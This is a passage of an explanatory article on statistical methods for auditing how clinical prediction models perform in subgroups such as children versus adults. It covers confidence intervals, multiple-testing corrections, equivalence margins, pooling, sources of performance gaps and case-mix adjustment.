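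The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. The auditor draws patients from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then computes the AUROC of the sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of the 95% interval. The limits for AUROC never exceed 1, and the same procedure works for other measures, such as sensitivity and calibration. But the bootstrap cannot account for sick patients unlike those in the test set. If all 20 sick children in a test set have typical symptoms, so will every sick child in every redraw.

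### Several records from one patient

Many test sets contain several X-rays, sound recordings or hourly scores from each patient. Records from one patient resemble each other, so 18 recordings from one child provide less information than one recording from each of 18 children. For a simple average such as sensitivity, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With 18 recordings per child and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 9.5, and the correct interval is about three times as wide as one that treats the recordings as independent.

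The auditor should therefore redraw whole patients, keeping all of a patient's records together. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, compared this approach with redrawing single samples, using simulated data modeled on a blood test for pigs, with 100 animals and six samples from each. When most of the random variation was between animals, redrawing single samples gave "95%" intervals that contained the true AUROC in only 55% to 65% of simulations. Redrawing whole animals raised this to about 94%. When the animals barely differed, both methods reached about 94%.

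Clinical data show the same effect. In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy*, the model made several predictions for each participant. Resampling participants instead of predictions made the AUROC confidence intervals about 2.6 times as wide.

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) had 21 positive records for a bone marrow disorder, but these came from only four patients, one of whom contributed nine. The AUROC was 0.71, and it fell to 0.62 when the researchers capped each patient at ten records. The confidence interval from resampling whole patients then ran from 0.44 to 0.77. This range includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with random guessing. An audit table should therefore give the number of patients with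 the condition as well as the number of positive records.

### An interval for the gap itself

To judge whether a model does worse in children, the auditor needs an interval for the difference between the two AUROCs. If the groups contain different patients, their errors are independent and their variances add:

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software manual, gives the same rule with DeLong's variances. In the example, the gap is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 and its standard error is √(0.000148 + 0.004205) = 0.066. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19, so the model could be anywhere from slightly better to much worse in children than in adults.

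With ten times as many children, 200 of them sick and 3,800 not, the same gap of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.024 and a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11. The model almost certainly ranks children less accurately than adults, although the difference could be very small.

The bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for a gap. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) redrew its test data 10,000 times and each time calculated the difference in AUROC between the two subgroups. Each redraw kept the numbers of positive and negative cases fixed, which prevents a small subgroup from ending up with no positive cases.

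#### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Readers often conclude that there is no difference between two groups if their confidence intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this as a common misinterpretation.

Let the two standard errors be a and b, and the gap d. The two intervals are completely separate only if:

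d > 1.96(a + b)

The interval for the gap excludes zero if:

d > 1.96√(a² + b²)

A gap between two groups can be statistically significant even though their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the groups are independent and their standard errors are a and b, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96(a + b), but the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96√(a² + b²). The second limit is always smaller because (a + b)² equals a² + b² + 2ab. When the standard errors are equal, the limits are 3.92a and 2.77a, so the intervals separate only at a gap 41% larger than significance requires.

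In the example with 200 sick children, the intervals overlap slightly even though the gap is significant. The adults' interval runs from 0.776 to 0.824 and the children's from 0.700 to 0.780. The observed gap is 0.06, which is more than the 0.047 needed for significance but less than the 0.064 needed for the intervals to be separate. A reader who looked only at the overlap would miss a gap that the data support.

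#### Patients who are in both groups

The formula for independent groups fails if some patients belong to both. A patient who moves from the emergency department to intensive care contributes scores to both settings, and a patient with a long illness may have records from before and after turning 18. The full formula includes the covariance, which measures how the two errors move together:

SE(gap)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance

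Shared patients usually make the covariance positive, since a patient who is hard to classify lowers both AUROCs. The formula that assumes independence then gives an interval that is too wide. The covariance can also be negative, which makes the interval too narrow. For example, a patient may have high scores throughout a stay but develop sepsis only after reaching intensive care. Those scores count as false alarms on the ward and as correct predictions in intensive care, so they lower one AUROC and raise the other.

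A comparison between a subgroup and the full test set always counts the subgroup's cases on both sides, so the two estimates are not independent. If children make up 30% of urgent cases and the model's sensitivity is similar at all ages, the formula for independent groups makes the confidence interval for the difference about 36% too wide.

When groups unavoidably share patients, the auditor can resample whole patients, assign each patient's records to the appropriate groups, and recompute both AUROCs and their difference. DeLong and colleagues designed their method for two tests that score the same patients, so it fits a comparison of two models better than a comparison of two care settings that share only some patients.

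### Testing many subgroups

Suppose a model works equally well in 20 subgroups and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no gap. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find no gap is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing sensitivity, specificity and calibration in each subgroup adds more tests, and so more chances of a false alarm.

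The subgroup with the lowest estimated AUROC will tend to look worse than it is. Suppose 20 subgroups each have 20 events and 380 non-events, and the true AUROC is 0.80 in all of them. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.06, and the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.69 on average.

Several corrections limit false alarms when an audit tests many subgroups. They use p-values, and a p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. The Bonferroni correction flags a subgroup only if its p-value is at most 5% divided by the number of tests. Holm's method applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, then divides 5% by one fewer test for each next-smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false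 discovery rate, the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's limit at 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags every subgroup up to that rank.

The table applies the three methods to an audit of 20 subgroups. The four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.012, and the others are above 0.2.

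| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| **Subgroups flagged** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

Without correction, the auditor would flag all four. Stricter methods miss more real gaps. In the example with 200 sick children, a true gap of 0.06 has about a 71% chance of being significant if the auditor tests only that gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the chance falls to about 31%.

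Bissoto and colleagues may have missed a real gap in their X-ray audit because they corrected for the number of tests. They compared each of 32 subgroups with all other images, and only one AUROC gap was significant, in a cluster of images that an algorithm had found, where the AUROC was 0.67. But the published intervals for front-to-back and back-to-front images imply that the gap of 0.05 between them has an interval of about 0.03 to 0.07, before any correction.

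Papers often report corrected p-values alongside uncorrected confidence intervals. In *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents*, Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) applied Holm's method to 72 comparisons between models but, as they noted, did not adjust the 95% intervals. Each interval is valid on its own, but a reader cannot expect all 72 to contain the true value.

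Corrections also rely on p-values that can be wrong in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models for predicting death in intensive care across 158 subgroups. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true gap between the models, the procedure detected a gap 61% of the time, while large-sample theory predicted 29%. The two rates were close in groups of about 200 or more patients.

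#### Guarantees for all subgroups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to compute limits that hold for every subgroup at the same time. They need only a model's predictions and the true outcomes on data held out from training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the performance gap between each subgroup and a target, such as the average over all patients.
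2. Redraw the data with replacement and record how far each subgroup's gap moves from its original value, scaled to allow for the size of the subgroup.
3. Keep only the largest of these movements, and repeat many times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the largest movements and use it to set a limit for every subgroup.

Since the limit covers the largest error among all subgroups, it covers the others too. The bootstrap also captures how the estimates for overlapping subgroups vary together, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

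Cherian and Candès use one procedure to certify that a subgroup is safe and another to flag it as a problem. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so the first procedure limits the chance of even one false certificate, while the second limits only the share of flags that are false. They tested the flagging procedure on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. Allowing 10% of flags to be false, they searched combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least five percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25, including groups that an audit by race alone would not have examined.

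For audits that search for subgroups, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find a few candidates and the other to test them.

The guarantees are exact only in large samples. In one simulation with 100 test points, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 84%. The method also applies directly to measures that are averages over individual patients, such as sensitivity or specificity, but not to AUROC, which is an average over pairs of patients.

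### When an audit finds no significant gap

An audit may find no significant gap just because its groups are too small. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. In the example with 20 sick children, the audit has only about a 15% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06. For 80% power, it would need about 270 sick children, or 5,400 children in all at 5% prevalence.

Hanley and McNeil published a table of the sample sizes needed to detect a difference between two AUROCs. With a one-sided test and 80% power, detecting a difference between 0.825 and 0.900 requires 176 patients with the condition and 176 without it in each group. They warned that a small study with no significant result may well have missed a real difference.

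Whether a gap is statistically significant can depend more on the number of events than on the size of the gap. In simulated audits by Roy and colleagues, a gap of 0.27 in error rates between racial groups was significant for 11 of 16 diseases, while a gap of 0.19 between food-security groups was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the condition, compared with about 123 in the smaller food-security group. Adu Bonsu found that 75% of subgroups defined by one trait had adequate statistical power, but only 31% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three.

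#### Equivalence margins

To show that a model works about equally well in two groups, the auditor must first set an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The auditor can then claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin on both sides. The table uses a margin of 0.05 and the same 5,000 adults as before, with an AUROC of 0.80. Prevalence among the children is 5% throughout.

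| Children's AUROC | Sick children | Gap (95% CI) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 20 | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19) | Undecided |
| 0.74 | 200 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | Real gap, perhaps within the margin |
| 0.79 | 20 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.13) | Undecided |
| 0.79 | 1,000 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | Equivalent within the margin |

A conventional test would find "no significant difference" in both the third and fourth rows, but only the fourth supports the claim that the model works about equally well in both groups. In the third row, with 20 sick children, the gap could be as large as 0.13. When equivalence is judged by the confidence interval, an auditor cannot show it by collecting too little data, because a smaller sample makes the interval wider.

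Many analysts use a 90% interval for equivalence because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even with this looser rule, an audit needs about 500 sick children to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05 when the true gap is zero. If it only matters whether the model performs worse in children, the auditor can check one end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

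The margin is a clinical judgment, and the auditor should set it before seeing the results. Adu Bonsu chose 0.10 as the smallest AUROC difference that matters clinically, but doctors would find that figure hard to judge because AUROC does not correspond to a number of patients harmed. A margin for sensitivity is easier to discuss. For example, a hospital might accept at most five more missed cases per 100 sick children than per 100 sick adults.

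Cherian and Candès extend this idea to many subgroups. The auditor sets a tolerance, and their method certifies subgroups whose gap is within it, while limiting the chance that any certificate is wrong. The method certifies few subgroups when the sample is small. In one simulation, it certified 15% of the subgroups that were truly within the tolerance when it had 100 test points, and 71% when it had 1,600.

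### Partial pooling

An auditor with few patients in a subgroup can combine the subgroup's own result with the results from other subgroups. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it moves extreme estimates toward the average. A common version is:

pooled estimate = w × subgroup's AUROC + (1 − w) × average AUROC

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs across subgroups, and the auditor estimates it from the data. A subgroup with a large standard error gets a small weight w, so its estimate moves further toward the average. The table uses an assumed average of 0.80 and an assumed τ of 0.03.

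| Subgroup's own AUROC | Events | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 20 | 0.065 | 18% | 0.79 |
| 0.74 | 200 | 0.020 | 68% | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.068 | 16% | 0.77 |

The argument for pooling is that extreme results in small subgroups are partly luck. If 20 equally good subgroups produce a worst estimate of 0.69, moving that estimate back toward 0.80 makes it more accurate. Pooling usually reduces the average error over all subgroups. It also provides an interval that can have a 95% probability of containing the true value, which is how readers often misinterpret a confidence interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that an interval can have this probability if the analyst adds assumptions about which values are plausible beforehand. Pooling does this by treating the subgroups as similar.

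Pooling can hide a real failure, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the subgroup is newborns, and the model really is almost useless for them. Their own interval runs from 0.47 to 0.73, clearly below 0.80. After pooling, the estimate is 0.77 and the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.82, which includes 0.80. Pooling assumes that newborns resemble the other subgroups, which is what an audit is supposed to test.

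*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that models of this kind may estimate fairness measures more accurately, but objects that they do not allow the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. Average accuracy is a good goal for someone ranking 100 hospitals, but an auditor needs to find the one subgroup where the clinical model fails, and will often accept some false alarms to do so.

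For a high-priority subgroup, Adu Bonsu recommends collecting more data, using shrinkage as an interim adjustment, or restricting the model's use. Unlike the other two, shrinkage changes only the estimate, without adding information about the subgroup or protecting its patients in the meantime.

An auditor who uses pooling should publish the subgroup's own estimate, interval and number of events beside the pooled figure. Pooling more similar subgroups also helps, for instance newborns with other infants instead of with all patients. If the subgroup's interval excludes the pooled estimate, as it does for the newborns here, the subgroup probably does not belong in the pool.

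## Why a model can do worse in one group than another

A statistically significant gap shows that a model performs differently in two groups, but not why. The model may be at fault, for example because its training data included too few children. But even a model that uses its inputs as well as possible can do worse in one group, because patients with and without the outcome may be harder to tell apart in that group.

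*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model without faults should still perform better in one group than another. Its standard is the best possible model for a given set of inputs, which gives each patient a risk equal to the true frequency of the condition among people with the same inputs. If 30% of patients with a certain heart rate, temperature and white cell count have sepsis, this model gives every patient with those values a 30% risk, and no model with only those inputs can do better. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so sampling error does not contribute to the gaps it predicts.

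### Four ways groups can differ

Covariate shift means that the inputs are distributed differently in each group, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. Suppose a model predicts death within a year from age, blood pressure and kidney function. Under covariate shift, ICU patients may have worse readings than outpatients, but an ICU patient and an outpatient with the same three values have the same risk.

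Under outcome shift, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but patients with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group. For example, blood pressures might be similar in an ICU and on a ward because drugs keep them normal in the ICU. An ICU patient with a normal reading then has a higher risk of death than a ward patient with the same reading.

Label shift means that the condition is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both. A collapsed lung might look the same on X-rays from an ICU and a clinic but occur ten times as often in the ICU.

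Under presentation shift, the condition is equally common in both groups but produces different signs. In one emergency department, pneumonia might be as common among infants as among adults but look different on the infants' X-rays.

Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, children and adults differ in how often they have sepsis and in what counts as an abnormal heart rate.

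The table shows which measures must be equal across groups for the best possible model. Equal calibration means that a given predicted risk corresponds to the same true frequency in each group. "No" means the measure can differ between groups, and usually will.

| Pattern | Equal calibration, group not an input | Equal calibration, group an input | Equal sensitivity and specificity, group not an input | Equal sensitivity and specificity, group an input |
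|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome shift | no | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation shift | no | yes | no | no |

No row has "yes" throughout, so an auditor who requires every measure to be equal would reject even the best possible model.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves similar results for covariate shift and label shift and illustrates them with simulated patients. Covariate shift is typical of prognosis, where the inputs are causes of a future event. In the simulation, the spread of true risk differs between care settings, so a perfectly calibrated model has an AUROC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The average risk is one third in both general practice and hospital, but the hospital patients' risks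 are closer together, which makes those patients harder for the model to tell apart.

Label shift is typical of diagnosis, where the disease causes the signs. In the simulation, a test result follows N(0,1) in patients without the disease and N(1,1) in patients with it, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 at any prevalence. But a model trained where 20% of patients have the disease underestimates risk where 50% do. For a patient whose result is halfway between the two averages, it predicts a risk of 20% when the true risk is 50%.

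Adding the care setting as an input corrects the predicted risks. It also raises every score in the high-prevalence setting, so at a shared threshold, sensitivity rises and specificity falls there. As in the earlier example of shifted scores, the AUROC within each setting does not change.

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart disease models from a public collection. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and the later one varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. The evidence is thin, because only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models and the data included no calibration figures. Diagnostic models also often include causes of disease, such as age, so few fit the label shift pattern exactly.

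Finding the same AUROC and calibration in two settings is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Van Amsterdam argues that it mostly shows that the settings have similar patients. If one measure stays the same while the other changes, the settings differ and the model has withstood the change in the way the theory predicts.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions by training models on 50,000 synthetic records for each pattern. Giving the model the patient's group improved its predictions in every pattern except covariate shift, but made little difference when the other inputs already revealed the group. A newborn's chest X-ray, for example, looks unlike any adult's, so a flexible model trained on enough newborns can learn what is normal for them without an age field. The adult-trained models for enlarged hearts described earlier had no newborn data to learn from.

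### Selective testing

An audit can include only patients whose true condition is known, and doctors usually order the test that reveals it for patients they are worried about. In the electrocardiogram study described earlier, every patient had a heart ultrasound, and half had it within two days of the tracing. Doctors' reasons for ordering an ultrasound may differ between a ward and a clinic.

The distortion depends on why patients were tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outpatients have a heart condition, and a model detects it with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. Doctors see the same abnormal tracings as the model, so they order an ultrasound for 90% of the patients the model flags and 30% of the others. Among the patients tested, the model flagged about 76 of the 80 with the condition, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% and its specificity 64%. If the model is equally accurate in an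 ICU where everyone gets an ultrasound, both figures will be 84% there, and the audit will show differences in sensitivity and specificity that do not exist. Positive predictive value is unaffected, because testing depended only on the alert.

Calibration goes wrong when testing depends on something that isn't among the model's inputs, such as breathlessness. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 80% of people with the condition entered the data but only 40% of people without it, which doubles the odds of the condition. A true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 1 to 2 in the data, or a risk of 33%. A model that fits these data well overestimates risk in the full population, by the same amount in every group if selection is the same across groups.

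Selection that differs between groups is more dangerous. In another simulation, the data included 80% of people without the condition in both groups, but 50% of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. A true risk of 20% then appears as 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. Something similar could happen if sick outpatients often go to another hospital for their diagnosis. The audit would find good calibration in both groups, because its test data miss cases in the same way as the training data. Adding more patients from the same source would not help. An auditor would need to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors did not test.

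### Common causes in clinical data

Pfohl and colleagues use a reference model with unlimited data, whereas real models often have too few children to learn from. Too little data likely also caused a problem in their work on US census records, where a model predicting income was poorly calibrated for people grouped as "Other" by race and ethnicity. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. An auditor can test for the same problem in children by training a separate model for them or adding pediatric data. If either improves the results, at least part of the gap came from the original model.

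Normal values differ with age (newborns, for example, have faster heart rates than adults), so a model that is not given the patient's age can perform worse in some age groups. Adding age as an input solves this if the training data include enough patients of each age.

Case mix, the range of patients in a group, can affect performance even when the model and the measurements are the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 heart disease models. Their median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials, which select patients by strict criteria. Adjusting for differences between the two sets of patients raised the AUROC in the new data to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trial patients being more alike.

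Patients without the condition can also be harder to recognize in one setting than in another. Most ICU patients have abnormal vital signs whether or not they have sepsis, which probably contributes to the Epic model's lower AUROC there. But models can also do better in a specialist setting. In a study of ovarian tumors that Van Calster and colleagues also describe, 26% of tumors were malignant at cancer centers and 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centers.

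ICU staff measure blood pressure far more often than clinic staff, and an average of many readings is more precise than one reading. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* reports that when inputs are less precise where a model is used than where it was developed, discrimination falls and the predicted risks are too extreme. In the reverse case, discrimination tends to improve, but the predicted risks are too close to the average. A model developed on ICU averages and used on single clinic readings would therefore tend to rank outpatients by risk less accurately and exaggerate how much their risks differ.

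How often staff check patients also affects how often they find the condition. Across 27 studies of models for delirium (sudden confusion), staff assessed patients from once to several times a day with many different methods, and the reported frequency of delirium varied widely.

Labels can be less reliable in one group than in another. When seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.90 at every age, but 20% of the children recorded as having pneumonia do not have it. The model ranks those children against other children without pneumonia no better than chance. These label errors alone lower the measured AUROC in children to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82.

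Treatment can make an accurate model look wrong. If a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of organ failure without treatment, and treatment prevents half of the cases, only 15% of patients develop organ failure. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore compares predictions with the risk patients would have had without treatment. Auditors can't observe that risk directly, so they must estimate it using assumptions about who received treatment and why. Without this adjustment, a model would seem to overestimate risk most in the setting that treats patients most effectively.

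### How pooling can inflate a model

In the ten-patient example, pooling children and adults raised the AUROC. A model that knows only where a patient is shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 ICU patients, half of whom have a condition, and 1,000 outpatients, 5% of whom have it. The "model" gives every ICU patient a score of 1 and every outpatient a score of 0. Within each setting, all scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both. Overall, 550 patients with the condition and 1,450 without it form 797,500 pairs:

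| Patient with the condition | Patient without it | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU | outpatient | 475,000 | 475,000 |
| ICU | ICU | 250,000 | 125,000 (ties count half) |
| outpatient | outpatient | 47,500 | 23,750 (ties count half) |
| outpatient | ICU | 25,000 | 0 |
| **All pairs** | | **797,500** | **623,750** |

The pooled AUROC is 623,750/797,500, or 0.78. A real model would use both information about the setting and signs of disease, and its pooled AUROC would not show how much of its performance came from each.

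Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on real X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were similar in age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. The scanner and the urgency partly reflect where and how staff treated the patient, so the model's apparent skill came mostly from the circumstances of the X-ray.

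### Adjusting an audit for case mix

#### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a way to remove the effect of pooling. For each patient with the condition, the auditor takes the patients without it who are in the same setting, or of the same age, and computes the share of them with a lower score. The average of these shares is the covariate-adjusted AUROC. It is 0.5 for the model that uses only the setting. The blood-culture model described earlier has an AUROC of 0.68 in adults and 0.66 in children, so its adjusted AUROC must lie between those two figures, well below the pooled 0.80.

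The adjusted figure is still an average, weighted by the number of patients with the condition in each setting. In the example above, the ICU would have 91% of the weight and the clinic 9%, so a failure in the clinic would hardly change it. The auditor therefore still needs a separate figure for each group.

The adjusted curve also assumes that each group has its own threshold. *ROCnReg* (2020) explains that the curve's sensitivity at a given false positive rate is what a hospital would get if it set each group's threshold to produce that rate. A hospital that uses one threshold for everyone will get different error rates.

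#### Reweighting

Auditors can also ask how a model would perform if two groups had the same case mix. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases in both the ICU and the clinic. It detects 60% of mild cases in the ICU and 50% in the clinic. Severe cases make up 80% of the sick patients in the ICU and 20% in the clinic. Sensitivity is then 84% in the ICU and 58% in the clinic, a gap of 26 percentage points.

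The auditor gives each mild ICU case a weight of 4 and each severe one a weight of 1/4, so that the ICU's mix of mild and severe cases matches the clinic's. Sensitivity in the reweighted ICU is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The difference in severity therefore explains 18 points of the gap. The other 8 arise because the model detects mild cases less well in the clinic than in the ICU.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 100 ICU patients, the 20 mild cases carry 80% of the total weight, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 31 equally weighted patients. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that weighting is inefficient even when the weights are correct. Its method combines the weights with a model that predicts the size of the error from the patient's characteristics. The combined estimate is "doubly robust",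 which means it stays valid if either the weights or the error model is correct.

#### Conditional independence tests

Pfohl and colleagues use reweighting in a statistical test of whether a chosen variable explains a performance gap between groups. The variable can be the model's inputs, the true outcome or the model's score.

1. Train a second model to predict, from the chosen variable, how likely a patient is to belong to the subgroup.
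2. Compute the performance measure over all patients, using these probabilities as weights.
3. Subtract the result from the subgroup's own performance and compute a confidence interval for the difference.

If the interval for the gap after controlling for a variable excludes zero, patients with the same value of that variable have different results in different groups, so the variable does not fully explain the gap. The variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. If the model does not use the group as an input, controlling for the inputs should remove the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the outcome should remove it under label shift. Controlling for the score tests whether the model is equally well calibrated across groups.

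A bad model can pass these tests. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores a patient's readings and guesses has the same error rate for patients with the same inputs in either group. Case mix then appears to explain the whole gap, even if the model does badly because it was trained on too few children. A model that gives every child the average risk for children also passes a calibration test but cannot tell sick children from healthy ones.

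The tests also work only if some patients in the two groups resemble each other. If the inputs reveal which group a patient is in, as X-rays do for newborns, the weighting selects the newborns themselves and compares them with their own results, so the difference will be near zero however well the model performs. Adjusting for an input such as image quality may explain why the model does worse in newborns, but their images will be just as hard to read when the model is in use.

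When several causes act together, the share of the gap assigned to each can depend on the order in which they are changed in the calculation. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) averages each cause's share over all orders. Suppose a gap of 0.10 comes from a different scanner and different labeling. If changing the scanner first accounts for 0.07 and changing it second accounts for 0.05, the scanner's share is 0.06 and the labeling's is 0.04. The result depends on having listed the right causes.

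### What a gap proves

Researchers have disagreed about this question in the case of chest X-ray models. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, define bias as any real difference in performance between groups. Using three large datasets, they found that models more often classified sick patients from underserved groups as having "no finding". They argue that this error leaves people without treatment when they need it most.

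Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not show whether the models were biased. In one of the datasets, 14% to 21% of X-rays from women under 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 7% to 9% for women over 40. A model that reflects these rates will give younger women higher "no finding" scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will then call a larger share of sick younger women than of sick older women healthy, which is the pattern the study found in young patients.

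Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that biased labels can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose doctors missed the disease in 20 of 100 sick young patients and recorded them as healthy. A model that detects the disease in all 100 is scored as making 20 errors, while one that copies the doctors' mistakes is scored as making none. Testing on a random part of the same dataset cannot reveal this, because the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels.

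Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. According to *Diagnosis*, a short news article by Lee (2022), the original researchers accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about prevalence. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

The objections weaken the claim that the models learned to underdiagnose certain groups, but they do not show that the models are safe. Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not claiming the models are fair, and they acknowledge the argument that patients may suffer equally whatever the cause. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) treats such failures as a patient safety problem. It cites software for detecting diabetic eye disease that had 87% sensitivity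 in validation but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where specificity was as low as 14%. Part of the reason was poorer images from the cameras used for routine screening, which is useful for the developer to know, but the patients still received wrong results.

The cause of a gap does determine which repair can work:

| Main cause | What can help | What will not solve it |
|---|---|---|
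| Too few training cases | More data from the group, or a separate model | A new threshold alone |
| Different prevalence | Recalibration, or a threshold for each group | Retraining on more of the same inputs |
| More uniform patients | New inputs that separate them | Retraining or recalibration |
| Wrong labels | Expert relabeling | More data with the same labels |
| Selective testing | Testing a sample of untested patients | A larger sample of tested patients |

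Whether a hospital should use the model in the meantime depends on the harm to patients. In a hospital with very similar patients, an AUROC of 0.61 may be the best possible, and retraining would be wasted effort. But the model still ranks those patients poorly, and doctors should not rely on it to decide who gets the last ICU bed. Roller and colleagues argue that equal performance in all groups may not be feasible, and that a model with known weaknesses can still help if it carries clear warnings and no other decision support exists. They also want weak performance in a group to lead to work on that group, possibly including a separate model.

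"Best possible" also depends on the inputs, which developers choose. A model using only readings that are informative in adults may be the best possible for those readings and still do badly in infants. Adding age in days or feeding history might make it much better. Evidence that case mix explains a gap therefore does not show that the gap is unavoidable.

The gap between groups can shrink because the better-served group gets worse results, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested methods for reducing gaps in models for skin lesions and chest X-rays. They accepted a method only if overall performance fell by no more than a preset margin, and several of the versions with the smallest gaps did not meet this requirement. One method makes the model discard information about the patient's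 group. Franco and colleagues warn that this can also remove useful medical information, since fluid around the lungs was present in 28.5% of their X-rays from patients aged 40 or under and 45.6% of those from patients over 60.

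## Imaging models built for adults, tested on children

Hospitals that want software to help read children's scans often find only products developed on adults. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* that developers train and validate most chest imaging systems on adults in high-income settings. Doctors can still use these products on children, and several research groups have measured the results.

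Researchers collect existing hospital images of children and have experts record what each one shows, ideally without seeing the software's output. They then run the adult software on the same images without retraining it, usually at the manufacturer's threshold, and compare its answers with the experts'. To tell whether the software does worse in children, they also need to know how well it does in adults. Some test it on adult images, usually from another hospital, while others use results from the manufacturer or an earlier paper.

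### Twenty studies, fewer groups of children

Laborie and colleagues' 2026 scoping review, *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, screened 5,642 abstracts and kept 20 studies, mostly of X-rays and CT scans. They reported that all but two studies found a drop in performance, and that the models did worst on children aged two or under in every kind of task.

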